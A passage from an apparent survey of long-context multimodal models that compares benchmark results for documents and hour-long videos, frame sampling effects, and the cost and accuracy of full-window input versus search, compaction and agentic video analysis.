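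Huybrechts and colleagues suggest that Gemini's small number of tokens per page loses fine print but works well for pictures, which are larger and easier to recognise. GPT-4o mini doesn't fit this explanation well. They counted 636 tokens a page for it, more than for Gemini and fewer than Nova Lite's 1,626, yet it was the best of the three at words in page images and the worst at pictures. Training probably matters more than the number of tokens.

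A needle's position in the document made little difference. Nova Lite did slightly worse on needles with pictures when they were in the middle, and Gemini showed no pattern.

All three models were small and cheap when the researchers chose them, and newer models would surely do better. The benchmark's main value is its design, which puts the same needle into the same report in three forms.

### Telling reading errors from long-input errors

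Asking each question with a short input and a long one also gives a measure of how much each kind of error contributes. If a model scores R with only the pages that hold the answer and F with the whole file, then

reading error = 100 − R, long-input error = R − F

For Gemini 1.5 Pro on Visual Haystacks, the reading error is 11.6 points and the long-input error is 31.0. *AVIR* (2026) made the same comparison for two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL 3B and InternVL3 2B, giving them either a whole document or only its relevant pages. Both models did well with either input when the document had one or two pages. Beyond three pages, both did much worse with the whole document, and InternVL3 got worse still beyond eight. For models of this size, extra pages can hurt performance even in documents that are short relative to a million-token window.

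Another method is to replace the picture with text. In an analysis within *MMLONGBENCH*, Wang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-VL-32B on page images and on text that a program had read from the same pages. They looked separately at questions with answers in plain text and at questions that need a chart, a figure or the layout:

| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 8K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in plain text, page images | 85.4 | 60.6 | 26.2 |
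| Answer in plain text, extracted text | 78.7 | 74.5 | 64.3 |
| Answer needs visuals, page images | 41.2 | 41.6 | 34.3 |
| Answer needs visuals, extracted text | 28.2 | 28.3 | 19.4 |

With short documents, the model read plain text from page images as well as it read the extracted text, so it can read the pages. With long documents, its score fell 59 points on images and 14 on text. This comparison somewhat favours text, because document length was measured in image tokens, and the words on a page take fewer tokens than its image. When the answer depended on visuals, the model did better with images at every length, and its main weakness was already present at 8,000 tokens.

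A similar swap tests whether a model recognises what is in a picture. In one set of knowledge questions, Wang and colleagues replaced each photo, such as one of a building, with the name of its subject. Gemma 3 27B's score at 128,000 tokens rose by 26.4 points. Since the passages were the same in both versions, the gap had little to do with finding the right passage and came largely from difficulty connecting a photo to the words that describe its subject.

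*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* adds a needle that is an image of text. If a model finds a sentence about a lighthouse as typed text but not as an image of that text, it is bad at reading text in images. If it finds both but misses a picture of a lighthouse, it has trouble matching images.

All these methods treat the two errors as separate amounts, and that is too simple, because poor reading makes a long input more harmful. Attention gives an illustration. Suppose a blurred needle has a relevance score 10 higher than every other token, and a sharp one has a score 15 higher. In the softmax formula, the blurred needle gets a weight of

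e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 6,450) ≈ 0.77

among the tokens of 25 pages at 258 tokens each, and

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 51,600) ≈ 0.30

among those of 200 pages. The sharp needle keeps more than 0.98 in both cases. Someone who tested only the short document would find that the model reads the blurred needle and would blame the later failure on length. A sharper image would have prevented it. Real models have many layers and the scores here are invented, but the pattern fits *Document Haystack*, in which length cost much more with page images than with extracted text.

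Wei and colleagues conclude instead that length matters when an input exceeds a model's limit and explains little below it. *CLBench-V*, their test with maps, financial reports and scientific figures, has 3,443 questions from 14 datasets. For Qwen3.6-27B, they found no relation between the score and the number of tokens (r = −0.004) and almost none between the score and the number of images (r = −0.08). For InternVL3.5-30B-A3B, the negative relations were slightly stronger, but these came from a few very long inputs. The financial reports exceeded that model's limit, and it scored zero on all of them. With those reports excluded, longer inputs went with slightly higher scores in both models.

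This is weaker evidence about the effect of length than it seems, because the questions with long inputs in *CLBench-V* differ from the ones with short inputs. A subway map can be harder to use than a scientific paper many times its length. *Document Haystack* varied the length and kept the questions the same. Longer inputs may well make each task harder, even if length explains little of why one task is harder than another.

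*CLBench-V* is more useful for its list of failures, several of which are neither reading errors nor long-input errors. Besides missing the relevant part of an image, models matched evidence to the wrong figure or company, misapplied values they had read correctly, relied on their training over the input, identified facts but not the rule behind them, or answered in the wrong format. GPT-5.4 scored 0.28 on questions that require applying new information and 0.07 on those that require learning a new rule or conclusion from the input.

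The overall ranking in *CLBench-V* depends heavily on one dataset of 1,063 multiple-choice questions about scientific figures. InternVL3.5 scored 0.48 on it, while the other five models scored between 0.09 and 0.16. Without that dataset, InternVL3.5's overall score would fall from 0.28, the highest of the six, to 0.20, narrowly the lowest.

Refused requests can also look like long-input errors. In *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA*, Ak, Mohta and colleagues (2026) gave whole PDFs to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its accuracy on LongDocURL was 42.6 points lower for documents of 125 to 150 pages than for documents of 50 to 75, mainly because Anthropic capped requests to that model at 100 pages. The service rejected longer files, and each rejection counted as a wrong answer. The researchers also ran Qwen3.5 models on their own computers, giving them every page as a separate image,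 and the accuracy of those models varied by at most 5 points over the same range.

When Ak and colleagues sent Sonnet 4.5 page images instead of PDFs, they had to merge pages into shared images for documents of more than 100 pages, which lowered the resolution. To see whether this explained Sonnet's weak results, they looked at documents of at most 50 pages from the other collection, MMLongBench-Doc, which needed no merging. The three Qwen models still beat Sonnet by 5 to 11 points. Merging added to Sonnet's errors on documents of more than 100 pages, but it doesn't fully explain the weak results.

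### Tested lengths and advertised lengths

The table compares the longest visual input in these tests with the length each model's maker advertised or, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the length its maker trained it for.

| Model | Type | Advertised length (tokens) | Longest tested input with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | about 1,000,000 | 128,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | about 1,000,000 | 128,000 |
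| Gemini 2.0 Flash | closed | about 1,000,000 | 128,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | 200,000 (1,000,000 in a beta) | PDFs of about 150,000 on average |
| GPT-4o | closed | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| Nova Lite | closed | 300,000 | 200 pages, about 325,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | open | 10,000,000 | eight images, in Meta's tests |
| Qwen3.5-9B | open | 256,000 | documents of about 66,000 on average |
| Gemma 3 12B | open | about 130,000 | 512,000 |
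| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | open | 32,000 | 512,000 |

Closed models with million-token windows have scores only for inputs about an eighth of that length, while researchers tested two small open models at 4 and 16 times the length their makers intended. The figure for Nova Lite is the researchers' average token count per page multiplied by 200. It exceeds the model's window, so Amazon's service may have shrunk the pages of the longest documents.

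Tests stop short of a million tokens partly because researchers want to compare many models on the same input. *MemLens* (2026), which tests memory for long conversations with pictures, gave 27 multimodal models inputs of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens because many of them do not support 256,000. It went up to 256,000 only for systems that store notes outside the model's context window. Caps on images also limit test length, and one ended Claude 3.7 Sonnet's run in *MMLONGBENCH* at 16,000 tokens.

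Real documents are also shorter than the windows. According to *VistaTree* (2026), half of the documents in MMLongBench-Doc have 28 pages or fewer, and half of those in LongDocURL have 78 or fewer, although the longest has 468. On average, answering a question requires evidence from fewer than two pages. Even the longest document therefore tests whether a model can find a page or two, and provides little evidence of whether it could add up figures from all 468. *VistaTree* gave whole documents from both collections to Claude Opus 4.8, the newest closed model in any of these studies. None of the studies includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

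Results at 128,000 tokens are a poor predictor of results at longer lengths. In the padded-document tests by Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3 12B scored about the same at 128,000 tokens, but Gemma scored much higher at 256,000.

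## How well do models follow hours of video?

Strong models now answer most multiple-choice questions about an hour-long video correctly. In *VideoNexus*, Long, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 85.0 percent on LVBench, a benchmark whose videos average 68 minutes. The same model scored 40.5 percent without any video, well above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Half of the questions depend on a passage of 17 seconds or less. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can find a moment in an hour of video, but weak evidence that it can follow the whole hour.

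### A secret word in three hours of video

Google ran the first public needle tests on hours of video and audio for its 2024 report on Gemini 1.5. In the video test, the researchers wrote a secret word across one frame of a long recording and asked the model for the word. In the audio test, they inserted a few seconds of speech in which someone named a secret keyword. They varied the recording's length and the needle's position, and counted how often the model returned the right word.

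The longest inputs were three hours of video at one frame a second and 22 hours of audio, according to the news summary *Context Is Everything*. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind, quoted in *the one and a half gemini*, gave the limits as 2.8 million tokens of video and two million of audio. The two accounts agree if each of the video's 10,800 frames takes about 259 tokens and each second of audio about 25. Prompt Engineering Guide's *Gemini 1.5 Pro* describes recall as near-perfect up to a million tokens in text, video and audio.

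Hugging Face's *TimeScope* (2025) argues that needle tests that insert still images into videos measure visual search. A sentence printed across a frame stands out from the rest of the recording, like a magic number inserted into essays, so a model can find it without following the events around it.

Gemini 1.5 Pro did much worse at finding an ordinary scene than at finding an inserted needle. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports a test in which Google asked its models for the colour of a T-shirt that robot arms try to fold, and the time at which this happens. The scene lasts one second in a 46-minute video. In three attempts, Gemini 1.5 Pro named the right colour once and never came close to the right time. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right colour in all three, gave the exact time once and was within three seconds in the other two. Three attempts at one question are too few to measure accuracy, but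 they show that near-perfect needle recall did not guarantee that a model could find an ordinary scene.

### Questions about real events

*HourVideo* (Chandrasegaran, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 500 videos from cameras that people wore while cooking, shopping or repairing things. The videos last 20 to 120 minutes and come with 12,976 questions, each with five options. Many questions, such as whether the wearer spent more time cooking or playing the piano, or how to get from the building entrance to the apartment, require information from several parts of a video. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received one frame every two seconds, scored 37.3 percent, while guessing would score 20 percent. Three people who answered 213 of the questions scored 85.0 percent.

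At that rate, the average HourVideo recording gives about 1,370 frames, or roughly 350,000 tokens at the 258 tokens per frame that Google then used. That is well within the range in which the model had found nearly every needle.

LVBench has 1,549 questions about 103 YouTube videos. *Caption-once, Frames-on-Demand* (2026) lists the six abilities it tests: recognising people and things, understanding events, retrieving key details, locating events in time, reasoning and summarising. The question writers also marked the shortest stretch of video containing the evidence, which makes LVBench useful for studying how much of a video is needed to answer a question.

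TimeScope hides clips of five to ten seconds in videos of one minute to eight hours. Some questions need only one frame of the clip, such as which mode of transport it shows. Others ask the model to list words from several clips in order, or to count how many times a man swings an axe. Of the models that Hugging Face tested in July 2025, only Gemini 2.5 Pro kept strong accuracy on videos longer than an hour. Many other models had trained on at most 256 frames per video. Spread evenly over eight hours, 256 frames are almost two minutes apart, so a ten-second clip has a 9 percent chance of appearing in one of them.

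People still do much better than models on some hour-long videos. *Perception Test 2025* (2026) describes a competition that asked questions about walking-tour videos of an hour or more. The best entry, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe short segments, scored 78.0 percent, compared with 99.6 percent for people. Because the test had 59 questions, the entry's score has a standard error of about five points.

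### A few seconds out of an hour

Long and colleagues calculated how often evenly spaced frames would capture the evidence for an LVBench question. If frames are Δ seconds apart and the evidence lasts d seconds, the chance that at least k frames show it is

p = d/Δ − k + 1, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Averaged over the 1,534 questions with a marked time, this gives:

| Frames over the whole video | Seconds between frames | At least one frame shows the evidence (%) | At least two frames (%) |
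|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 45.9 | 24.5 |
| 384 | 10.5 | 72.8 | 54.6 |
| up to 1,024 | 4 | 80.7 | 70.9 |
| up to 2,048 | 2 | 82.8 | 78.5 |

The one-frame figures cannot exceed 83.7 percent because the marked time for 250 questions is a single instant, and the formula gives those questions a chance of zero.

With only 64 frames, a model would see some of the evidence for almost half of the questions. Going from 1,024 frames to 2,048 adds only two points. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 85.0 percent with about 2,035 frames per video at 66 tokens each, or 134,000 tokens, plus up to about 100,000 for sound. The median piece of evidence appears in eight or nine of those frames, which take up fewer than 600 tokens. To answer a question that depends on it, the model has to pick out those frames and can ignore more than 99 percent of its input.

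Choosing frames well can matter more than having many of them. GPT-5 scored 60.1 percent on LVBench with 384 evenly spaced frames. It scored 68.4 percent with an average of 92 frames per question when it used VideoSeek, a system that lets the model choose which parts of a video to examine.

Many other long-video benchmarks need even fewer frames. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu et al., 2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 to 600 frames on 30 benchmarks whose videos average at least five minutes. On 12 of them, the score never rose by as much as five points. On nine, it was still rising at 600 frames.

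### Removing the video

Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 85 points on LVBench. If it kept every answer it got right without the video, the video and its sound accounted for 44.5 of those points.

Song and colleagues ran this kind of check on 115 video benchmarks. On 35 of them, a model could score within five points of the full-video result without any video. Claude Opus 5 came that close on 17 benchmarks after seeing only the answer options, without the question. On 13 more, a model did so after reading both the question and the options. On the other five, methods that used the answers to other questions in the same benchmark came that close.

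A model could solve 19 percent of the benchmarks published up to 2024 without any video, and 34 percent of those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suspect that AI-written questions make the answers easier to recover from text. However, a benchmark also counts as solvable without video if the model given the video scores near chance, since almost any method can match a score that low. That model usually received only 32 frames, so some of its low scores may be due to missing the relevant footage.

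The same researchers shuffled the frames in one test and gave models only one continuous tenth of each video in another. On the 51 benchmarks that had both tests, models kept a median of 96 percent of their accuracy with shuffled frames and 78 percent with a tenth of the video. A model that had to follow the order of events should lose much more accuracy from shuffling.

Some benchmark makers delete questions that a model can answer without the video. Chandrasegaran and colleagues dropped any question that either of two versions of GPT-4 got right this way. This removes many shortcuts, but only those the chosen models used.

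### Subtitles and sound

Speech carries much of the information in many videos. Adding subtitles raised GPT-5's LVBench score with 384 frames from 60.1 to 66.5 percent. With subtitles and VideoSeek's choice of frames, GPT-5 reached 76.7 percent using only 27 frames per question.

*Video-MME-v2* (Video-MME Team, 2026) uses 800 videos that average only 10.4 minutes, but it tests many closed and open models with different numbers of frames, and with and without subtitles or sound. Each question has eight options, so guessing gives 12.5 percent. People scored 94.9 percent. The table gives accuracy per question. Gemini received the sound itself, while the other models in the table received text. The Qwen models ran with reasoning on.

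| Model | Type | Frames | Pictures only (%) | With subtitles or sound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | one a second | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5 | closed | 50 | 44.7 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | open | 512 | 48.8 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | open | 64 | 39.3 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | open | 512 | 28.5 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | open | 64 | 32.6 | 43.9 |

The largest Qwen model scored about the same with 64 frames and subtitles (48.9) as with 512 frames and no subtitles (48.8). The smaller Qwen model did worse with 512 frames than with 64, so adding frames does not help every model.

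The comparison between Gemini and GPT-5 is uneven because Gemini received one frame per second, or about 620 frames for an average video, twelve times as many as GPT-5. Some of Gemini's lead probably comes from that difference.

### The same frames for closed and open models

Accuracy usually falls as videos get longer. On LongVideoBench, GPT-5.4 scored 87.3 percent on clips of 8 to 15 seconds and 64.7 percent on videos of 10 to 60 minutes, according to *HIMMEL* (2026). In *Video-HolmesV2* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 82.8 percent on videos of 10 to 20 minutes and 66.5 percent on films of 60 to 150 minutes. But the questions about the long videos are different and may be harder.

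Huo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DramaVQA*, avoided this problem by asking the same questions with four amounts of surrounding video. They wrote 20,000 questions about 12 television dramas. Each question is about a single passage, 1.2 minutes long on average. The model sees that passage within 7.6 minutes, 43 minutes or 9.3 hours of video, or within the entire series, which averages 38.9 hours. They kept only questions that three language models had all answered wrongly without the video, and checked that no other passage in the series would fit the question.

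Except where noted, every model in the table received 256 evenly spaced frames without sound. The frames included printed subtitles, and the researchers added boxes with the characters' names. Scores are percentages on a subset of about 1,000 questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6 ran with reasoning off.

| Model | Type | 7.6 minutes | 43 minutes | 9.3 hours | 38.9 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
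| Gemini 3.5 Flash | closed | 77.5 | 61.2 | 43.9 | 37.1 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | closed | 73.2 | 49.2 | 32.2 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 67.2 | 45.2 | 29.9 | 27.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | open | 70.5 | 49.9 | 34.9 | 32.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, 512 frames | open | 75.4 | 56.1 | 36.1 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open | 69.9 | 48.0 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, text only | open | 23.1 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| Time between 256 frames | | 1.8 seconds | 10 seconds | 2.2 minutes | 9.1 minutes |

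People scored 81.0 percent at the shortest length, only a few points above Gemini 3.5 Flash. When models get the same number of frames, closed models have no general advantage here. Gemini leads the best open model by 7 points at 7.6 minutes and 11 at 43 minutes, but both open models beat GPT-5.5 at every length.

The collapse at 38.9 hours comes mostly from the sampling. With nine minutes between frames, a passage of 1.2 minutes contains a frame only about 13 percent of the time. Suppose a model did as well as Gemini does on short videos whenever a frame fell in the right passage, and otherwise scored 23.1 percent from the text alone. It would score

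0.13 × 77.5 + 0.87 × 23.1 ≈ 30 percent,

which is within the range of the real scores. Reasoning cannot recover what no frame shows. Switching it on raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 42.5 to 58.9 percent at the shortest length with 512 frames, but only from 24.2 to 25.2 over a whole series.

The same number of frames can also take very different numbers of tokens. Gemini 3 models use about 18,000 tokens for 256 frames sent as video, at Google's default of 70 tokens a frame, and about 287,000 for the same frames sent as separate images, at the default of 1,120 tokens each. In Qwen models, 256 frames of 1280 by 720 pixels would take about 236,000 tokens at full size, and 512 frames would fit in a 256,000-token window only if each took 500 tokens or fewer.

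None of these amounts fills even a third of a million-token window. At 70 tokens a frame, the window holds about 15,000 frames, or one every nine seconds over 38.9 hours. That is about as dense as the sampling in the 43-minute setting, where Gemini scored 61.2 percent. The *DramaVQA* scores for whole series therefore reflect only 256 or 512 frames. A test that filled the window might produce much higher scores if the model could read the subtitles at so few tokens a frame.

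Testers have practical reasons for using so few frames. *Event-STVG* (2026) sent GPT-5.6 Sol 900 frames from ten-minute videos, and all 30 requests failed with a context-limit error, even with frames of 512 by 288 pixels. Those frames would total only about 156,000 tokens under OpenAI's counting rule for GPT-6 Astra, so the limit may have come from the service the researchers used or from a different counting rule. Requests to Gemini 3.7 Flash with 1,200 frames failed because they were too large to send.

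*Video-Index* consists of 840 questions that passed checks by Song and colleagues. When all models received the same fixed input, Claude Opus 5 scored more than 37 points higher than every open model. However, the selection puts some open models at a disadvantage, because the researchers had removed questions that two small Qwen models could answer, one of these models using 32 frames.

### Questions that need many scenes

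*ScaleLong* (Ma et al.) tests 23 models with questions at several timescales about the same videos, which average 86 minutes. The models did best on short clips and on the story as a whole, and worse on stretches in between. A model may be able to answer a question about the whole story from a few typical scenes, without following every event. Giving the models more visual tokens improved their reasoning at every timescale.

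*LF-VideoQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, 2026) contains questions that no single scene can answer. Its 94 films average 112 minutes and were chosen from 2023 or later so that models would be less likely to know them from training. The questions are about what a character knows or believes. For example, one is about how Logan's trust in Wade has changed in *Deadpool & Wolverine*. A complete answer has to connect three scenes. At minute 35, Wade promises that an agency can repair Logan's ruined world. At minute 61, he admits that he is not sure, and at minute 112 Logan sees the agency refuse.

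On average, the evidence for a question comes from 4.2 scenes spread over 23 minutes, about a fifth of the film, compared with a median of 17 seconds in LVBench. Models write their own answers, so they can't guess by eliminating options. Another model then measures recall by checking which of the required claims each answer contains.

Shaar and colleagues tested four families of open models. The video models received one frame every five seconds, or about 1,340 for an average film, which leaves at most 190 tokens a frame in a 256,000-token window. They also replaced the film with its subtitles, written descriptions of ten-second clips, or both. Models did better with the video, so here the pictures contained evidence missing from the dialogue and descriptions.

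Even so, the best of these models reached barely half the recall of a model that read the screenplay, and that model's own answers were far from complete. Missing claims were a bigger problem than wrong ones. An AI system wrote the questions from the screenplays, and some are flawed. Two reviewers checked 150 of them and agreed on keeping 83 percent.

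## When is it better to search or compress than to fill the window?

Searching a long source usually costs far less than sending all of it, and on most text tests the answers are about as good. Filling the window makes more sense when an answer depends on most of the source, when no search term would find the evidence, or when many questions share one input. Compression is a third option, which gives the model the whole source in fewer tokens per page or frame.

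### The price of a full request

GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens. According to TrustList, a request with more than 272,000 input tokens pays double that price for all its input, and one and a half times the usual $40 per million for output. The longest input OpenAI allows therefore costs

922,000 × $16 / 1,000,000 = $14.75

before the model writes anything. One token over the threshold raises the cost of the input from $2.18 to $4.35.

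Claude Fable 5.2 has the same basic prices, according to Vonk's *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (2026). Anthropic dropped its surcharge for long requests with Opus 4.6, so the table assumes a flat price. Gemini 4 Neon, the middle model of Google's current family, costs $3 per million input tokens, and TrustList found no threshold on Google's price list (*Gemini 4 Neon*).

| Model | 16,000 input tokens | 922,000 input tokens | 922,000 tokens from the cache |
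|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.13 | $14.75 | $0.74 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.13 | $7.38 | $0.18 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $0.05 | $2.77 | $0.14 |

The last column applies when the service has recently processed the same opening text and kept the result, so it does not have to compute the keys and values again. Storing the input costs extra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the price is $10 per million tokens for 30 minutes, and the long-request rule appears to double it. A first request that stores 922,000 tokens would then cost $18.44, and each later question $0.74. Ten questions would cost about $25 with the cache and $148 without it.

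Caching matters most for agents, which resend their whole history at every step. Suppose an agent adds 4,000 tokens at each of 230 steps, until its history holds 920,000. In total, it resends about 105 million old tokens, which cost $21 at Fable 5.2's cached price and would cost $843 at its full price. Makers now compete on the cached price. Willison (2026) notes in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that OpenAI cut its cached price from $1 to $0.40 per million tokens with the new model, while the ordinary input price fell only from $10 to $8.

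The cost of sending images also depends on how each company counts visual tokens. The lawyer's folder of 250 scanned pages and 50 photos takes 946,000 tokens in Claude Fable 5.2 and 336,000 in Gemini 4, so sending it once costs $7.57 with Fable and $1.01 with Gemini 4 Neon. Sending it to GPT-6.2 Astra with the photos on the "high" setting would cost up to about $12.70, if that model counts images the same way as GPT-6 Astra.

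An open model has no single list price, because each host sets its own and users can also rent the hardware. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) ran GLM 5.2, an open model with a million-token window, on sixteen Nvidia H100 processors. At the $3.85 per processor-hour they quote, the machine costs $61.60 an hour, or about a dollar for each minute a request occupies it. An hour's rent would buy 22 full-window requests to Gemini 4 Neon or four to GPT-6.2 Astra, so renting saves money only for someone with a steady stream of work.

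### The wait

A long input delays the first word of the answer and slows down the rest. Published figures for the first delay are rare. Subquadratic reports about 10 seconds for a million tokens, but its product is designed for speed on long inputs, so other models may well take longer.

Belcak and colleagues found that several open models took about twice as long to write each token at long context lengths as at short ones on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer that Nvidia sells for running models locally. The slowdown is larger on servers that handle many users at once. Raising the context limit from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens cut the number of tokens the same processors wrote per second by a factor of 3.6 with GLM 5.2, 5.6 with Kimi K2.6 and 7 with Qwen 3 Coder Next. Most customers don't pay more for this slowdown, because model makers usually charge the same price per token at any length. OpenAI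 is an exception and charges more above 272,000 tokens.

### Searching text

Belcak and colleagues conclude from tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 13 text benchmarks that long contexts are unnecessary. For seven benchmarks with long inputs, they stored each document as a file and gave the model a command line. The model searched the file for a name or number, read a passage around the match (usually no more than 6,000 characters), and searched again. In most runs the context could not exceed 16,000 tokens. When it reached 12,000, the model wrote a brief of what it needed for the remaining work and continued in a fresh context that held only the task and the brief, a step called compaction.

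In one run, the model had to translate a sentence from Kalamang, the language in Meta's tests of Llama 4, using a grammar of about a million characters. It searched the grammar for a word from the sentence and read 36 lines around a match.

The table compares this method with a baseline that received the full input. Scores are out of 100. Costs are for running GPT-5.6 Sol on the whole benchmark at list prices. LOONG contains questions about sets of financial reports, legal cases and papers. In BABILong, the model must combine or count short facts hidden in books. Counting-Stars uses a text with 32 numbers scattered through it. The single-needle test had a limit of 48,000 tokens.

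| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, full | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.6 Sol, full | GPT-5.6 Sol, search | Cost, full | Cost, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 | $79 | $90 |
| LOONG | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 | $1,090 | $423 |
| AA-LCR | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 | $38 | $12 |
| RULER, 256K and 500K | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 | $726 | $45 |
| BABILong, 64K to 1M | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 | $284 | $16 |
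| Counting-Stars | 98.5 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 | $44 | $5 |
| Single needle | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 | $56 | $0.80 |

The savings are convincing, but the accuracy gains are probably exaggerated. Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens, which is too small for any of the *RULER* inputs or for the longest ones in BABILong and the needle test. GPT-5.6 Sol has a large enough window, yet its 65.5 on *RULER* is far below the 84 to 93 that open base models reached at 256,000 tokens in the Youtu team's comparison. It scored exactly 80 percent on the needle test, which has been easy for models since 2024. That score looks more like complete failure at some lengths than missed sentences.

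On some tests, models also wrote much more before answering when they searched. On LOONG, Opus 4.5 produced about 190 tokens per question with the full input and about 4,200 when it searched. Some of its nine-point gain may come from this extra reasoning, which a model can also do with a full window. With Opus 4.5, the LongBench v2 baseline took in only about 35,000 new tokens per question, too few for documents of up to two million words, so it also seems to have read selectively. The fairest comparisons are Counting-Stars, where the inputs fit in the window and the models wrote less when they searched, and GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-LCR. In these, search raised scores by about one point or less and cut the cost by more than two-thirds.

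On the other six benchmarks, the context grows as an agent works on a task such as repairing software. Belcak and colleagues compared an agent that keeps its whole history with one that compacts it at limits between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. Compaction changed scores by −3.7 to +5.6 points. On the 500 software repairs of SWE-bench Verified, the best compaction setting raised Opus 4.5's score from 70.0 to 74.8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 84.4 to 88.8. But the history stayed below about 32,000 tokens in half of Opus's uncompacted runs and below about 18,000 in half of GPT's, so these results are weak evidence about an agent whose history reaches a million tokens.

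Compaction also saves less money than the paper's headline figures of 2.2 to 8.8 times, which assume that providers would charge less for short contexts. At list prices, the 500 repairs cost $420 when Opus 4.5 kept its full history and $296 to $380 with compaction. With GPT-5.6 Sol, compaction raised the cost from $168 to between $184 and $203, because it reduced cached tokens, which are cheap, but increased output, which is expensive, by up to 70 percent.

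### Where keeping everything helps

Compaction lowered accuracy on FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that each need facts from two to fifteen Wikipedia articles, by 1.3 to 3.7 points across both models and all four limits. Both versions of the agent searched for articles, but one kept everything it had opened and the other kept only its latest brief. A model that writes a brief halfway through can leave out a detail that matters only once it reads a later article.

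Smaller models' scores dropped more. With a 16,000-token limit, Step 3.7 Flash fell from 70.0 to 56.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified, Gemma 4 31B from 65.2 to 58.0, and Qwen 3 Coder Next from 53.0 to 3.6. Qwen's score fell mostly because its verbose work left too little room between compactions.

Compaction is certain to fail on some tasks. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that tosses coins and must later name the result of one particular toss. A summary of limited length cannot hold an ever-growing list of results. Their remedy is to save the full record in a file and let the agent search it.

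Searching works as long as there is something to search for. A short program can count words exactly, so *RULER*'s counting tasks suit a model with a command line. OOLONG's lists require the model to categorize each entry first, so an agent would have to read the whole list in pieces and keep a tally. Scanned pages are harder still, because a text search finds nothing in a picture, and extracted text lacks the page's charts and layout. None of the 13 benchmarks tests images.

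When the evidence for a question is scattered, misses add up whether a model searches, compresses or fills the window, so the best method is the one that misses the least.

After the first request, price is no longer a strong argument for search. On AA-LCR, Opus 4.5 with search used about 29,000 new tokens, 90,000 cached tokens and 3,000 output tokens per question, which would cost 37 cents at Fable 5.2's prices. At the same prices, a question about 922,000 cached tokens costs 30 cents with an answer of the same length. But the first reading of those tokens costs $7.38, so filling the window is cheaper overall only if users ask more than 100 questions before the cache expires.

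### Letting the model choose what to watch

Google's agentic video understanding, which the company launched on 1 September 2026, applies the idea of search to video. In agentic mode, Gemini works in a loop, which Google's developer guide illustrates with a question about the three main arguments of a lecture:

1. The model decides what it needs first, in this case the transcript.
2. It calls an internal tool, which loads only that material. The tool can supply a transcript, sound or the frames of one stretch of video.
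3. The model examines the result and decides whether it needs more. In the example, it loads frames to check the lecturer's slides.
4. When it has enough evidence, it writes the answer.

PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* (2026) gives the figures from Google's charts. Google tested Gemini 3.7 Flash at low resolution with a high level of reasoning, and compared agentic mode with the default of one frame a second:

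| Benchmark | Tokens per question, default | Tokens per question, agentic | Accuracy, default (%) | Accuracy, agentic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | 80,900 | 33,600 | 73.7 | 79.0 |
| 1H-VideoQA | 397,600 | 47,700 | 87.5 | 88.5 |
| LVBench | 300,300 | 36,000 | 85.1 | 88.6 |

Google's two headline figures, 88 percent fewer tokens and 7 percent better quality, come from different benchmarks. The 7 percent is the relative gain on Minerva, a test of complex reasoning, where token use fell by only 58 percent. The largest savings came on the two tests with long videos. That makes sense for LVBench, where most questions depend on only a short passage.

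Agentic mode cuts the cost by less than it cuts the token count. PPC Land estimates from Google's chart that a 1H-VideoQA question costs about $0.25 by default and $0.10 in agentic mode, a saving of 60 percent. It suggests that the saving is smaller because the agentic loop makes the model write more reasoning, which is charged at the higher output price.

Google chose the benchmarks and ran the tests itself. It did not publish waiting times, and a model that loads material in several steps may well take longer than one that reads it once. Google recommends the default mode for clips under five minutes when speed matters, and for questions that need every frame. Its guide lists the feature for four Flash models but not for Gemini 4.

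### Fewer tokens for each picture

Compression keeps the whole source in the input, so the relevant parts don't have to be located in advance. The simplest method is a lower resolution setting. In Google's *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5*, the low setting scored 84.7 percent on VideoMME, a set of questions about videos, compared with 85.2 percent at the normal setting. It used 66 tokens per frame instead of 258, about a quarter as many.

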